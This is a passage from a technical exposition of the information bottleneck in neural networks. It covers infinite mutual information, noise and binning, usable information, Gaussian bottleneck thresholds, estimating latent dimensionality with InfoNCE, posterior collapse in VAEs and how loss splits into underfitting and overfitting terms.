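A layer with one neuron carries infinitely many bits about a continuous input X if its output T rises steadily with X. If we divide the range of T into 1,024 equally likely cells, knowing the cell gives 10 bits about X. About a million cells give 20 bits, and the cells can always be made finer. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) turns this into a short proof. Mutual information between continuous variables is defined as the least upper bound of the values obtained by dividing both into cells, and here finer cells raise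 the value without limit.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that if the distribution of X has a continuous part, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights in networks with tanh, sigmoid, softplus or leaky ReLU activation functions. This holds at any width, so reducing the latent dimension to one does not make I(X;T) finite. Since I(T;Y) is at most H(Y), the bottleneck objective is also infinite and cannot be meaningfully minimised.

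Functions that merge many inputs can avoid this. *GILBO* points out that the sign of a continuous number carries only 1 bit about it. The ordinary ReLU function outputs zero for every negative input, so a ReLU layer can also carry finite information about its input.

Discrete inputs lead to a different problem. Digital images are discrete because each pixel takes one of a limited number of values, although *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes that a continuous model is appropriate because there are so many possible images. Researchers who measure I(X;T) usually treat the n examples in their data set as the only possible inputs, each equally likely. With strictly increasing activation functions, almost any choice of weights gives different inputs different values of T. T then identifies the input exactly, and I(X;T) = log₂ n. For 50,000 examples that is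 15.6 bits in every layer, before and after training. The relevant information also stays constant, at I(X;Y). Amjad and Geiger point out that these values change only when two inputs merge or separate, so the gradient of the objective is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has no direction to follow.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) trace both problems to the fact that a deterministic network can keep information about X in arbitrarily fine variations of T, even if later layers have fewer neurons. Nearly every such network therefore has a code that identifies each training example, like the one in the thought experiment, but it normally lacks a decoder that can turn these tiny differences into separate answers.

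### Noise, rounding and the choice they require

Real computers have finite precision, so a network's input information is always finite. But the rounding is so fine that two examples in a data set rarely have the same T. To get a value that varies with the weights, researchers have to round more coarsely or add noise, and that value then depends on the amount of rounding or noise.

Goldfeld and colleagues showed this for rounding with a small tanh network and 4,096 equally likely inputs. The true value of I(X;T) is 12 bits, or 8.3 nats, throughout training. When they sorted each neuron's output into bins, the estimate changed during training in a way that depended on the bin size, and it approached 8.3 nats as the bins got smaller. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* describes the opposite extreme, where the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, so most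 points share a bin and the estimates of both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are close to zero. Such estimates led to the dispute over whether trained networks compress, which a later section covers.

With Gaussian noise on each neuron, I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a single tanh neuron that has inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the neuron's weight is 1, with no bias, its outputs before the noise are −0.995, −0.762, 0.762 and 0.995. The smallest gap is 23 times the noise, so if the inputs are equally likely, T carries almost exactly 2 bits. If the weight is 5, the outputs are within 0.0001 of −1 or 1. The noise hides the difference within each pair, and T carries 1 bit. Reducing the noise to 0.00001 restores the second bit with the same weights. When I(X;T) falls in a noisy network,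 the noise around different inputs is therefore overlapping more, as *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) explains.

Training the network with the noise in place makes the noise level less arbitrary, because the decoder has to work despite the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues did this with a four-layer network on handwritten digits. It made 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 50 with a noise level of 0.05, 51 with 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. Accuracy therefore rules out high noise levels but does not single out one. The output of a tanh neuron lies between −1 and 1, so its SNR is at most one divided by the noise variance, and its capacity is at most 4.3 bits at a noise level of 0.05 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. A neuron with unbounded output has no such limit, because larger weights can make any fixed noise negligible. The variational bottleneck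 prevents this by penalising large means and small variances.

Amjad and Geiger considered several remedies, including adding noise, rounding the output to a predicted label, and using different rounding rules for the two terms of the objective. They concluded that networks trained with bottleneck methods succeed because of modifications like these rather than because of the principle itself. That seems slightly harsh, since the 1999 method already allowed random encoders. But the principle does not determine how much noise a neural network should have, and without noise or rounding it gives the network no usable training objective.

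### Relabelling and the difficulty of decoding

Another drawback of mutual information, even when it is finite, is that it does not change under reversible relabelling, as the first section noted. If g is reversible, the data-processing inequality gives I(X;g(T)) ≤ I(X;T), and applying it to the inverse of g gives the opposite inequality, so the two are equal. The same argument holds for I(T;Y).

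This is convenient for comparing layers that use different coordinates, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) lists it among the reasons for describing layers by I(X;T) and I(T;Y). But it is a weakness when training a classifier. A simplified version of an example from Amjad and Geiger has four equally likely photographs, two of dogs and two of cats, and a representation T that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Code A puts the dogs at 0 and 1 and the cats at 2 and 3. Code B puts the dogs at 0 and 2 and the cats at 1 and 3. For both codes, I(X;T) is 2 bits and I(T;Y) is 1 bit, so the bottleneck objective gives them the same score for every β. However, a decoder that checks whether T is above 1.5 classifies every photograph correctly with code A and does no better than chance with code B.

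Amjad and Geiger make the same point about robustness by constructing two networks with identical scores, only one of which still classifies an input correctly after a small amount of noise shifts it.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed to count only the information that a particular kind of decoder can extract. They first choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|T) be the lowest expected log loss that any decoder in V achieves when it sees T, and H_V(Y) the lowest it achieves without T. The usable information is

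I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

If V contains every possible decoder, this is the ordinary mutual information. For the photographs, let V be the decoders that compare T with one threshold and give a fixed probability of "dog" on each side. Code A has 1 bit of usable information. For code B, the best threshold is 0.5 or 2.5. Either one puts a single photograph on one side, where its label is certain, and three on the other, where the labels are split two to one. The expected loss is therefore ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and the usable information is 0.311 bits.

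Swapping the values 1 and 2 turns code B into code A and raises the usable information from 0.311 bits to 1 bit. Mutual information cannot increase this way, by the data-processing inequality, but usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues' main example is decryption, which would undo the scrambling of the encrypted photographs in the first section. The layers of a network can likewise add usable information. Usable information also depends on direction, so I_V(T→Y) and I_V(Y→T) generally differ. For linear predictors with Gaussian errors, it reduces to the variance explained by a linear regression.

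V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on the complexity of V and typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. Someone has to choose V, just as someone has to choose a noise level, but V can be the decoder that will actually be used, which is less arbitrary than choosing a bin width.

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, rebuilt the bottleneck objective around this idea. Their prediction term, I_V(T→Y), equals the variational lower bound on I(T;Y) from the previous section when the decoder is the best in V. They regard this term as the right target rather than an approximation to one.

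The compression term measures how well decoders in V can tell apart inputs with the same label. It is computed by giving the examples within each class arbitrary new labels, measuring the usable information that T has about these labels, and averaging over many such labellings. Code A has some of this unwanted information, because a threshold at 0.5 separates the two dogs. A code that puts both dogs at 0 and both cats at 1 has none. In practice, the network has three or four extra output heads trained to predict the arbitrary labels, and the encoder learns to make them fail.

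This term penalises the one-number memoriser if V includes decoders that can look up individual examples from its code, because those decoders can also learn arbitrary labels. If V contains only simple thresholds, the code is mostly harmless because no decoder in V can use it to look up individual examples.

Dubois and colleagues prove that if Y is a function of X, and T has all the attainable usable information about the label and none about the arbitrary labels, every decoder in V that minimises the training loss also reaches the best possible expected loss. Such a decoder cannot treat two inputs with the same label differently, so it cannot treat training examples differently from new ones. The theorem requires these conditions to hold for the true distribution, but an encoder trained on a finite sample meets them only approximately. In the paper's experiments, a stronger penalty steadily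 narrowed the gap between training and test performance, but beyond a certain strength it also removed information about the label.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After training and freezing an encoder, they searched for a decoder that fitted the training data but did as badly as possible on the test images. Its log loss was 1.41 with their method, 1.82 with the variational bottleneck, 1.90 with dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training) and 10.23 with no regularisation. Applying the penalty for a larger family than the decoder's own gave 1.94, and for a smaller one 1.54, so matching the family to the decoder worked best. This test was designed to resemble the theory, and in standard classification training their method did slightly worse than dropout.

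Across 562 convolutional networks, the unwanted usable information in a hidden layer had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the generalisation gap in accuracy. The best of the four other measures tested, which was based on how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights, had a correlation of 0.39, although it had reached 0.48 in an earlier study by a different group.

Later work has used the idea mostly for analysis. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) applies a version that gives each example a value in bits, which is negative if the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to connect comparisons of networks' internal representations with comparisons of their behaviour. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation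 Learning*, also cite infinite values and invariance to relabelling as objections to I(X;T), but they replace it with a description length for the representations of training and test examples taken together. This measure stays meaningful for deterministic encoders.

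## How mutual information changes with the latent dimension

A wider representation can carry more bits, but whether the extra coordinates add information about the target depends on the data. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, a formula gives how much each coordinate adds. For most other data, researchers have to estimate this by training networks of different widths, and the result depends partly on the network and the estimator.

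### Jointly Gaussian X and Y

Suppose X is a set of weather measurements in one city and Y is a set of measurements in another. Canonical correlation analysis replaces the measurements in each set with weighted sums of them, chosen so that each sum is correlated with at most one other, which comes from the other set. The correlations within these pairs are the canonical correlations. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated sums are also independent, so the mutual information between X and Y is the sum of the mutual information within each pair.

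Take a pair with correlation ρ. Knowing the X member reduces the variance of the Y member to 1 − ρ² of what it was. The entropy of a normal variable changes by half the logarithm of its variance, so the pair shares

−½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits.

If the canonical correlations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the pairs share 1.198, 0.322 and 0.068 bits. If T consists of the best single sum, it keeps 1.198 bits about Y. The best two sums keep 1.520 bits, and all three keep 1.588 bits, which is I(X;Y). A fourth sum would add nothing, even if it accounted for most of the variation in X, because it is independent of Y.

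These figures assume that T stores each sum exactly, which takes infinitely many bits of input information. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, worked out the best encoder when the bottleneck objective penalises those bits. It adds independent Gaussian noise to each sum, with a signal-to-noise ratio of

(βρ² − 1) / (1 − ρ²),

and drops the sum altogether if β is below 1/ρ². A sum that stays in T contributes ½ log₂[(β − 1)ρ²/(1 − ρ²)] bits to I(X;T) and ½ log₂[(β − 1)/(β(1 − ρ²))] bits to I(T;Y).

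The thresholds for the three sums are 1.23, 2.78 and 11.1. Each equals 1/ρ², because a very noisy copy of a sum provides ρ² bits of relevant information per bit of input information. The same formula gives the flipped bit's threshold of 1.5625, since the flipped bit has a correlation of 0.8 with the original.

| β | Dimensions in T | I(X;T) in bits | I(T;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
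| 2 | 1 | 1.046 | 0.698 |
| 2.78 | 1 | 1.461 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.631 | 1.198 |
| 11.1 | 2 | 3.969 | 1.384 |
| 100 | 3 | 8.906 | 1.566 |
| limit as β grows | 3 | unlimited | 1.588 |

The number of dimensions jumps at each threshold, but the representation's information about the input and its information about the target both change continuously, because each new weighted sum of the inputs starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of zero. When the second sum is added, the first carries 0.876 bits about the target, out of a maximum of 1.198.

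At β = 5, two noisy dimensions happen to carry 1.198 bits about Y, the same as one dimension stored exactly. They use 2.63 bits of information about the input, while the exact dimension uses infinitely many. Limiting the number of bits instead of the number of coordinates therefore replaces a few exact sums with more sums, each stored less precisely.

When X predicts Y only weakly, β must be large before the best encoder retains any information about X. In an example from Chechik and colleagues with two inputs and one target, X explains 5% of the variance of Y, so the threshold is β = 20. At β = 15, the best encoder retains no information about X.

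### Estimating the curve for other data

Few real data sets are Gaussian, and canonical correlations capture only linear relationships. *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the number of coordinates that non-Gaussian data need by compressing both variables. One encoder turns X into T_X and another turns Y into T_Y, each with k coordinates. By the data-processing inequality, I(T_X;T_Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The procedure estimates I(T_X;T_Y) for increasing k until the estimate stops rising by more than its error bars. This value of k, called the saturation point, is the estimate of how many dimensions the prediction task needs.

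The estimate comes from InfoNCE, a widely used training objective. It draws a batch of N matched pairs of x and y, and a critic, which is a function with trainable weights, gives a score s(x,y) to every combination of an x and a y in the batch. The estimate is the average over i of

log₂ [ exp s(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ].

If the critic gives all combinations the same score, the estimate is zero. If it singles out the true partner of every x, the denominator is 1/N of the numerator and the estimate reaches its maximum, log₂ N. The estimate from a batch of 128 pairs therefore cannot exceed 7 bits. Below this limit, the estimate approaches I(X;Y) as the critic approaches log₂ [p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], up to a constant and the base of the logarithm. Gulati and colleagues averaged this estimate with a second one, based on picking out the true partner of every y.

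They tested the procedure on artificial data with a known answer. They drew a few hidden variables for X and a few for Y, and passed each set through a fixed random network that produced 500 observed numbers. In one test, each side had four Gaussian hidden variables, and the two sides shared 2 bits in total, half a bit per dimension. In the other, each side had one hidden variable, and the joint distribution was made of eight overlapping clusters arranged in a ring. The networks received fresh samples at each training step, so they could not overfit.

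Canonical correlation analysis found the right dimension only for the Gaussian variables, and only when the random networks were replaced by linear maps. Neural estimates did better, but the most common type of critic overstated the dimension. Its curve levelled off at five dimensions instead of four for the Gaussian data, and the critic used about seven instead of one for the ring of clusters.

### Why dot-product critics overstate the dimension

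That common critic takes the dot product of T_X and T_Y, multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. For a single Gaussian pair u and v, the ideal score, in natural units, is

[ρ/(1 − ρ²)] uv − [ρ²/(2(1 − ρ²))] (u² + v²),

plus a constant. One coordinate in each representation is enough to produce the term with uv, but it cannot also produce the two squares. Two extra coordinates solve this. T_X gets the coordinates −cu² and 1, T_Y gets 1 and −cv², with c the factor in front of the squares, and the products supply the missing terms. By this construction a dot product needs at most K + 2 coordinates to represent K Gaussian dimensions exactly.

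In the experiments, K + 1 latent dimensions were enough. With one hidden dimension, the encoders can place their outputs on a circle, so that the score depends on the cosine of the angle between them. Gulati and colleagues calculated that the best such critic falls short of the true information by at most 0.04 bits, which is less than the variation between training runs. With more hidden dimensions, they saw sphere-shaped outputs but did not calculate the shortfall. As a check, they added trainable squared terms to the dot product, and the curve for the Gaussian data then levelled off at four latent dimensions.

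For the ring of clusters, they only conjecture that a dot product may have to divide the distribution into roughly Gaussian patches and use separate coordinates for each. The estimate fell when they went from three clusters to four, which merge in pairs, and this supports the conjecture.

Their remedy, the hybrid critic, feeds T_X and T_Y into a small network with 64 hidden units, which computes the score. The encoders then don't need extra dimensions to make up for a simple scoring rule, and the curves levelled off at exactly four dimensions for the Gaussian data and one for the clusters. The hybrid critic also needed fewer samples for an accurate estimate on the clusters. The dot product is a restricted decoder in the sense of Xu and colleagues' usable information, so it partly measures how many dimensions T needs to suit that decoder.

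### The participation ratio

Training a separate network for every k is slow. Gulati and colleagues also trained a single hybrid network that was deliberately too wide, usually with 64 coordinates, and counted the dimensions it used. They computed the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of T_X and those of T_Y and took its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the two representations vary together along each direction. The participation ratio turns them into one number:

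(Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ².

Four equal singular values and sixty zeros give a ratio of 4²/4 = 4. If the nonzero values are unequal, the ratio is less than the number of nonzero values. Singular values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, like the correlations in the Gaussian example, would give 1.8²/1.26 = 2.57, although all three dimensions carry information.

That number depends on the formula. If we square the singular values first, the same three give 2.00. Another common measure, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised values, gives 2.75. According to the paper, there is no reason in principle to prefer one. All of the Gaussian tests had equal correlations in every dimension, which makes the formulas agree, so we can learn little from these tests about data with a few strong dimensions and many weak ones.

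On the equal-correlation data, one network with 64 coordinates recovered the number of hidden dimensions. It failed when each dimension carried too little information or when the batches were too small to sample all the directions. Training also became more stable as k grew beyond the number of hidden dimensions, with estimates varying less between runs.

### Noise and limited data

When Gulati and colleagues added independent measurement noise to the 500 observed numbers on each side, the estimated information fell, but with the hybrid critic it still levelled off at latent dimensions of four and one. Classical methods, which infer the dimension from distances between neighbouring data points, also found the right dimension on clean Gaussian data, but their estimates drifted towards 500 when noise was added. The noise spreads the points in 500 directions, but it is independent between X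 and Y, so it adds nothing to their mutual information.

Some noise is necessary when X and Y are two views of the same hidden state. If both were exact, reversible functions of the same continuous variable, I(X;Y) would be infinite and the curve would have no plateau.

With a fixed data set, a critic can learn to recognise individual training pairs, and the training estimate then rises towards log₂ N whatever the true information is. The protocol in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) addresses this by splitting the data into training and test sets and reporting the training estimate from the point in training where the test estimate is highest. The goal is to measure the information rather than to predict new pairs, and Gulati and colleagues found that this rule reduced the bias from overfitting. With this rule, about a thousand samples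 were enough to recover both hidden dimensions from the 500 observed ones. Abdelaleem argues that the number of samples needed depends on the hidden dimension rather than the observed one, if a low-dimensional representation of the relationship exists.

### Magnets and pendulums

The Ising model is a standard model of a magnet, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At a critical temperature of about 2.27 in the model's units, it changes from an ordered state, where most spins agree, to a disordered one. Gulati and colleagues simulated 10,000 configurations at each temperature on grids from 13 to 133 spins wide, and used one diagonal half of each grid as X and the other as Y.

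Below the critical temperature, the estimated dimension was about 1 and the information about 1 bit, as expected if the halves share only the overall direction of the magnet. Near the critical temperature, the dimension rose. Theory predicts that it should depend on the grid width multiplied by the relative distance from the critical temperature, and estimates from grids of different sizes fell on one curve when plotted against this product. This confirms the predicted scaling, but the theory does not give an exact dimension to compare with the estimates.

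The state of a single pendulum has two variables, an angle and an angular velocity, and the state of a double pendulum has four, two of each. Gulati and colleagues used videos of both, taking two consecutive frames as X and the next two as Y. The participation ratio was about 2 for the single pendulum and about 4 for the double pendulum.

However, they had to change the stopping rule. A pendulum's future is so predictable from its past that the estimate reached the 8-bit ceiling set by a batch size of 256, and the test estimate peaked well inside that saturated region. So they stopped at the first point where the test estimate reached a fixed fraction of its maximum, trying fractions from 80% to 100%. The estimated dimension of the single pendulum stayed near 2 but drifted towards 3 at the latest stopping points, while that of the double pendulum was close to 4 near the maximum. The best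 stopping point therefore seems to differ between the two, and if a system's dimension were unknown, there would be no correct answer to check the choice against.

### A pendulum with two and with eight latent dimensions

A follow-up by largely the same group looked at what the coordinates represent. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, trained on up to 1,000 simulated one-second videos of a single pendulum, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The method minimises

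I(X;T_X) + I(Y;T_Y) − β I(T_X;T_Y),

where X is a short window of frames, Y is the window starting one frame later, and both use the same encoder. A predictor network estimates T_Y as T_X plus a small change, as a physicist would describe motion over a short interval. With β set to 100, the compression terms had little influence, so the latent dimension was the main limit on the representation.

The estimated information rose from one latent dimension to two and then levelled off. To see whether the two coordinates describe the pendulum's state, Martini and colleagues trained small networks to read the angle and the angular velocity from the frozen representation. The errors for both quantities dropped sharply at two dimensions. The information also levelled off when the window reached two frames. One frame was enough to recover the angle, but the angular velocity required two.

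The two-dimensional representation formed a ring, with the angle varying around it and the angular velocity varying from its inner to outer edge. The objective does not specify this layout, because mutual information does not change under reversible relabelling, but the compression terms do fix the centre and overall scale.

With eight latent dimensions, the encoder still used about two, according to the neighbour-distance methods. These methods fail on noisy observations but work here because they are applied to the learned representation instead. The participation ratio was slightly higher than 2 because it measures how many straight directions the points extend in, and a curved surface extends in more directions than it has dimensions. A ring, for example, is one-dimensional but extends along two straight axes.

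The wider network was also much more reliable. Over ten training runs with two dimensions, a simple readout recovered the angle with an average error of 15.8 degrees, although the best run's error was only 1.6 degrees. With eight dimensions, the average error was 0.20 degrees and the runs hardly differed. Two dimensions can hold the state of the pendulum, but gradient descent often fails to find the right encoder without extra dimensions, so Martini and colleagues recommend training with more dimensions than necessary and then measuring how many the network uses.

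### Why a curve levels off

The simplest reason for a plateau is that T already has enough coordinates, and the tests with known answers show that the method can detect this. But a plateau can also appear too early. In the Gaussian example, the third dimension adds 0.068 bits to 1.520. With error bars of 0.1 bits, the curve would appear to level off at two dimensions, and an experimenter would miss the third, which is weak but real. Detection was easier in the artificial data because each dimension contributed half a bit.

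The ceiling on InfoNCE estimates can also create a plateau. Suppose that 20 hidden dimensions carry half a bit each, 10 bits in total, and the batch size is 128. The estimate cannot exceed 7 bits, so the curve will flatten at around 14 dimensions or sooner. Raising the ceiling by one bit requires doubling the batch size. Martini and colleagues point out that if the information grows in proportion to the number of variables, InfoNCE needs exponentially large batches. Other estimators have no such ceiling but vary more on limited data.

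In principle, one real number can store several others exactly, for instance by interleaving their decimal digits, so with unrestricted encoders and critics every curve would level off at k = 1. In the experiments, the curves level off at k = 4 for four hidden variables because small networks trained by gradient descent learn fairly smooth functions, which do not interleave digits. The saturation point therefore depends on the class of networks as well as the data. Gulati and colleagues list the choice of network among their method's limitations, and their evidence that the choice is harmless comes from a few settings in which the same small architecture worked.

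Even a correct count of dimensions applies only to the chosen X and Y. If each pendulum video had a different background colour, that colour would help match past frames to future ones, so it would take up dimensions without being part of the motion. Martini and colleagues mention such static features as a limitation, and their simulated videos contain no such features and no measurement noise. The height of the plateau grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of training videos, so it does not measure a fixed amount of information that a pendulum's past contains about its future.

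### Unused dimensions in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder reconstructs X from T, with the same noise and penalty as the variational bottleneck. Its loss can cause the mutual information to plateau as the latent dimension grows. If a coordinate reduces the reconstruction loss by less than its penalty, the total loss is lowest when that coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input, so it carries no information. Researchers call this posterior collapse when it happens to all coordinates. More often only some of them collapse, so increasing the latent dimension beyond a certain point just adds unused coordinates.

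Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived an approximate condition for total collapse. The decoder models the data as its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise of variance s², and a large s² reduces the penalty for errors, much like a small β. Under the condition, collapse occurs when s² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most.

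Li and colleagues tested this on eight-dimensional Gaussian data whose variances fell from 1 along the first direction to 0.905, 0.819, 0.741 and so on, using networks with four latent dimensions. As predicted, the average penalty reached zero at s² = 1. For Gaussian data, the best encoder keeps ½ ln(v/s²) nats about a direction with variance v if v exceeds s², and nothing otherwise. The four latent dimensions should therefore start to carry information one after another as s² falls below 1, 0.905, 0.819 and 0.741. At s² = 0.5 they should carry 1.09 nats in total, and the curve fitted to the trained networks gives 1.1.

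This resembles the thresholds of the Gaussian bottleneck, where the order in which dimensions appear depends on how well each direction predicts Y. In an autoencoder, however, the target is the input itself, so the order depends on how much each direction varies. An autoencoder with a strong penalty would drop a low-variance direction first, even if it is the one that matters for the label.

Training dynamics can also lead to collapse. *λ-VAE* (2026) compares two gradients on each coordinate's noise level. The reconstruction term reduces the noise, and the penalty pushes its variance back towards 1. When the reconstruction gradient is much smaller than the penalty gradient, the coordinate collapses. This happens most often with autoregressive decoders, which predict each word or pixel from the ones before it and are therefore less sensitive to T. Near collapse, the standard deviation approaches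 1 twice as fast as the mean approaches 0, so it is the earlier sign of collapse.

The loss also affects how much information T keeps. Livne, Swersky and Fleet (2019), in *MIM*, compared a variational autoencoder with a model of the same architecture whose loss rewards high mutual information between X and T. They reduced small images of clothing to 20 numbers each and trained both models with between 2 and 20 latent dimensions. Their model kept a lot of information at all but the smallest latent dimensions, while the autoencoder was prone to collapse and kept less, especially with more expressive networks. On handwritten digits, with 80 latent dimensions and the most powerful architecture they tried, a nearest-neighbour classifier working from T was right 96% of the time for their model and 81% for the autoencoder. The autoencoder was still the better model of the data, in that it assigned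 higher probability to new images.

Researchers usually count a latent dimension as in use if the encoder's mean for it has a variance above 0.01 across the data. This cut-off is arbitrary but seems to matter little. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) compared it with an entropy-based measure in 180 trained models of four types, and the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of dimensions.

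The same study found that collapsed dimensions can still contain information about the inputs. In models with more latent dimensions than the data required, Clapham and colleagues could decode class labels and other input properties from the collapsed dimensions after correcting for their tiny scale. The effect was strongest in identifiable variational autoencoders, whose prior depends on an additional variable such as the label. In these models, the label could be decoded from nearly every collapsed dimension, while in ordinary autoencoders of matched size, the collapsed dimensions predicted it no better than chance.

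The size of the noise explains how a dimension can be both collapsed and informative. In the deeply collapsed dimensions, the mean varied by only about 0.006 between inputs, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian noise, a sample of such a coordinate can carry at most about 0.00003 bits about the input, so the decoder gets practically nothing from it. But the encoder computes the mean without noise, and a classifier that receives the mean can rescale it and recover the label. Many users of autoencoders pass on the mean rather than a noisy sample, so a count of active dimensions can understate what their representations contain.

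## Underfitting as missing information, overfitting as surplus information

*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) states the common rule of thumb that a representation with too few dimensions reconstructs its input badly and one with too many does badly on new data. Curves of mutual information against latent dimension cannot show whether this is true, because they leave out the decoder's errors. To include those errors, we can split the expected log loss into parts and check which parts depend on the size of T.

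### Three parts of the expected log loss

As earlier sections showed, a decoder q(y|t) has an expected log loss of H(Y|T) plus the average divergence between p(y|t) and q(y|t). H(Y|T) itself splits in two, since it exceeds H(Y|X) by exactly I(X;Y) − I(T;Y). The expected log loss of an encoder and decoder together is therefore

H(Y|X) + [I(X;Y) − I(T;Y)] + E[D(p(y|T)‖q(y|T))].

The noise floor, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about the target that remains given the whole input. The bracketed term is the lost information, the relevant bits that the encoder discarded. By the data-processing inequality, it is never negative. The last term is the decoder error, which is zero only if the decoder's probabilities are correct.

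In the flipped-bit example, with a T that is itself flipped one time in ten, the noise floor is 0.469 bits and the lost information is 0.211 bits. T and Y agree 82% of the time. If a decoder fitted to a small sample puts this figure at 90%, its decoder error is 0.82 log₂(0.82/0.9) + 0.18 log₂(0.18/0.1) = 0.043 bits, which makes the total 0.723 bits. With more training examples, the estimate approaches 82% and the decoder error shrinks towards zero, but the lost information stays at 0.211 bits unless the encoder changes.

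A representation that is too small forces such a loss on every encoder. The relevant information in T cannot exceed I(X;T), which cannot exceed the latent capacity. If the capacity is C bits, the loss is therefore at least I(X;Y) − C, however much data there is. The bottleneck curve gives a tighter limit. In the flipped-bit example, these bounds alone would allow a T with 0.531 bits of input information to hold all the relevant information, but the curve allows only 0.320 bits. This loss of relevant information is underfitting. The bits are missing for training examples too, so the training loss is normally high as well.

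### What missing bits cost in errors

Fano's inequality, which the first section used for a binary target, converts missing bits into a minimum error rate for any number of classes K. Suppose that a decoder guesses the class from T and errs with probability e. To find the true class, someone who knows the guess could first ask whether it is right, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, the question of which other class is correct takes at most log₂(K − 1) more. So

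H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1).

With ten equally likely classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. If T has 2 bits of relevant information, 1.32 bits of uncertainty remain. The right-hand side reaches that value at e = 0.193, so every decoder errs at least 19% of the time. The minimum error rate is 42% with 1 bit of relevant information and 3.4% with 3 bits.

A T that gives the correct class 80.7% of the time, and otherwise one of the other nine at random, achieves the 19% error rate exactly. Other representations with 2 bits do worse. The T from the second section, which is either the correct label or a blank, carries 2 bits if it is the label 60% of the time, but the decoder has to guess at every blank, so it errs 36% of the time. A T made of two binary digits has only four values, so a decoder can choose at most four of the ten classes and errs at least 60% of the time.

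Squared reconstruction error has a similar floor. A linear autoencoder with k coordinates does best by keeping the k directions in which the data vary most, and its error is the variance along the directions it drops. If four directions account for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the variance, a two-dimensional latent loses 20% even with unlimited data. *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (Guo, 2026) used this floor to predict, without training a network, how wide a bottleneck must be. The method cuts the images into square patches, computes the covariance of the pixels within a patch, and counts the directions needed to keep 99% of the variance. On thirteen sets of greyscale images, the count matched the narrowest nonlinear patch autoencoder that met the same standard in ten cases, and was off by one channel (one number per patch) in the other three.

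As the standard loosened, the nonlinear networks needed progressively fewer channels than the linear rule predicts, so the rule does not set a minimum for all networks. In principle a single exact number can store everything, but narrow bottlenecks need more complex networks around them. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on simulated magnets with 256 inputs need more nonlinearity to reconstruct well as the bottleneck shrinks from 64 dimensions to 8 and then to 1. A network without enough nonlinearity has to merge or drop some of the input's independent features.

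Experiments with known hidden variables show the missing information most directly. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) trained encoders with different latent dimensions on data generated from a fixed number of hidden variables. When an encoder had fewer dimensions than there were hidden variables, a regression could recover a share of the hidden variables' variance on held-out points that was close to the ratio of dimensions to variables. With four dimensions for eight hidden variables, that share is about half.

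### Surplus information and the decoder

Adding bits to T that carry no information about Y changes neither the noise floor nor the lost information, so surplus information can only do harm by increasing the decoder error.

Suppose each input in the flipped-bit example comes with six irrelevant random bits and T keeps everything, so the surplus information rises by 6 bits. A standard result in statistics is that, for a large sample of n examples and a model family that contains the true distribution, each freely fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n ln 2) bits to the expected log loss. Each parameter also lowers the training loss by the same amount, so the generalisation gap grows by 1/(n ln 2) bits per parameter. With 10,000 examples, a decoder that keeps a separate probability for each of the 128 values of T has a decoder error of about 0.009 bits. A logistic regression with one weight per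 bit and a constant has 8 parameters and a decoder error of about 0.0006 bits. Each further irrelevant bit doubles the error of the first decoder but adds only 0.00007 bits to that of the logistic regression.

The two decoders read the same T, so they have the same surplus information, but one overfits sixteen times as much as the other. The serial-number example from the first section is the extreme case, since the lookup table and the rule that ignores serial numbers can both work from the same T.

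Surplus information lets a model fit noise, but how much it does so depends on the decoder and the sample. A small T doesn't prevent this, as the one-number code that memorises a training set showed. Some proofs show that less input information means a smaller gap, and the next section covers their premises.

### How many clusters a finite sample supports

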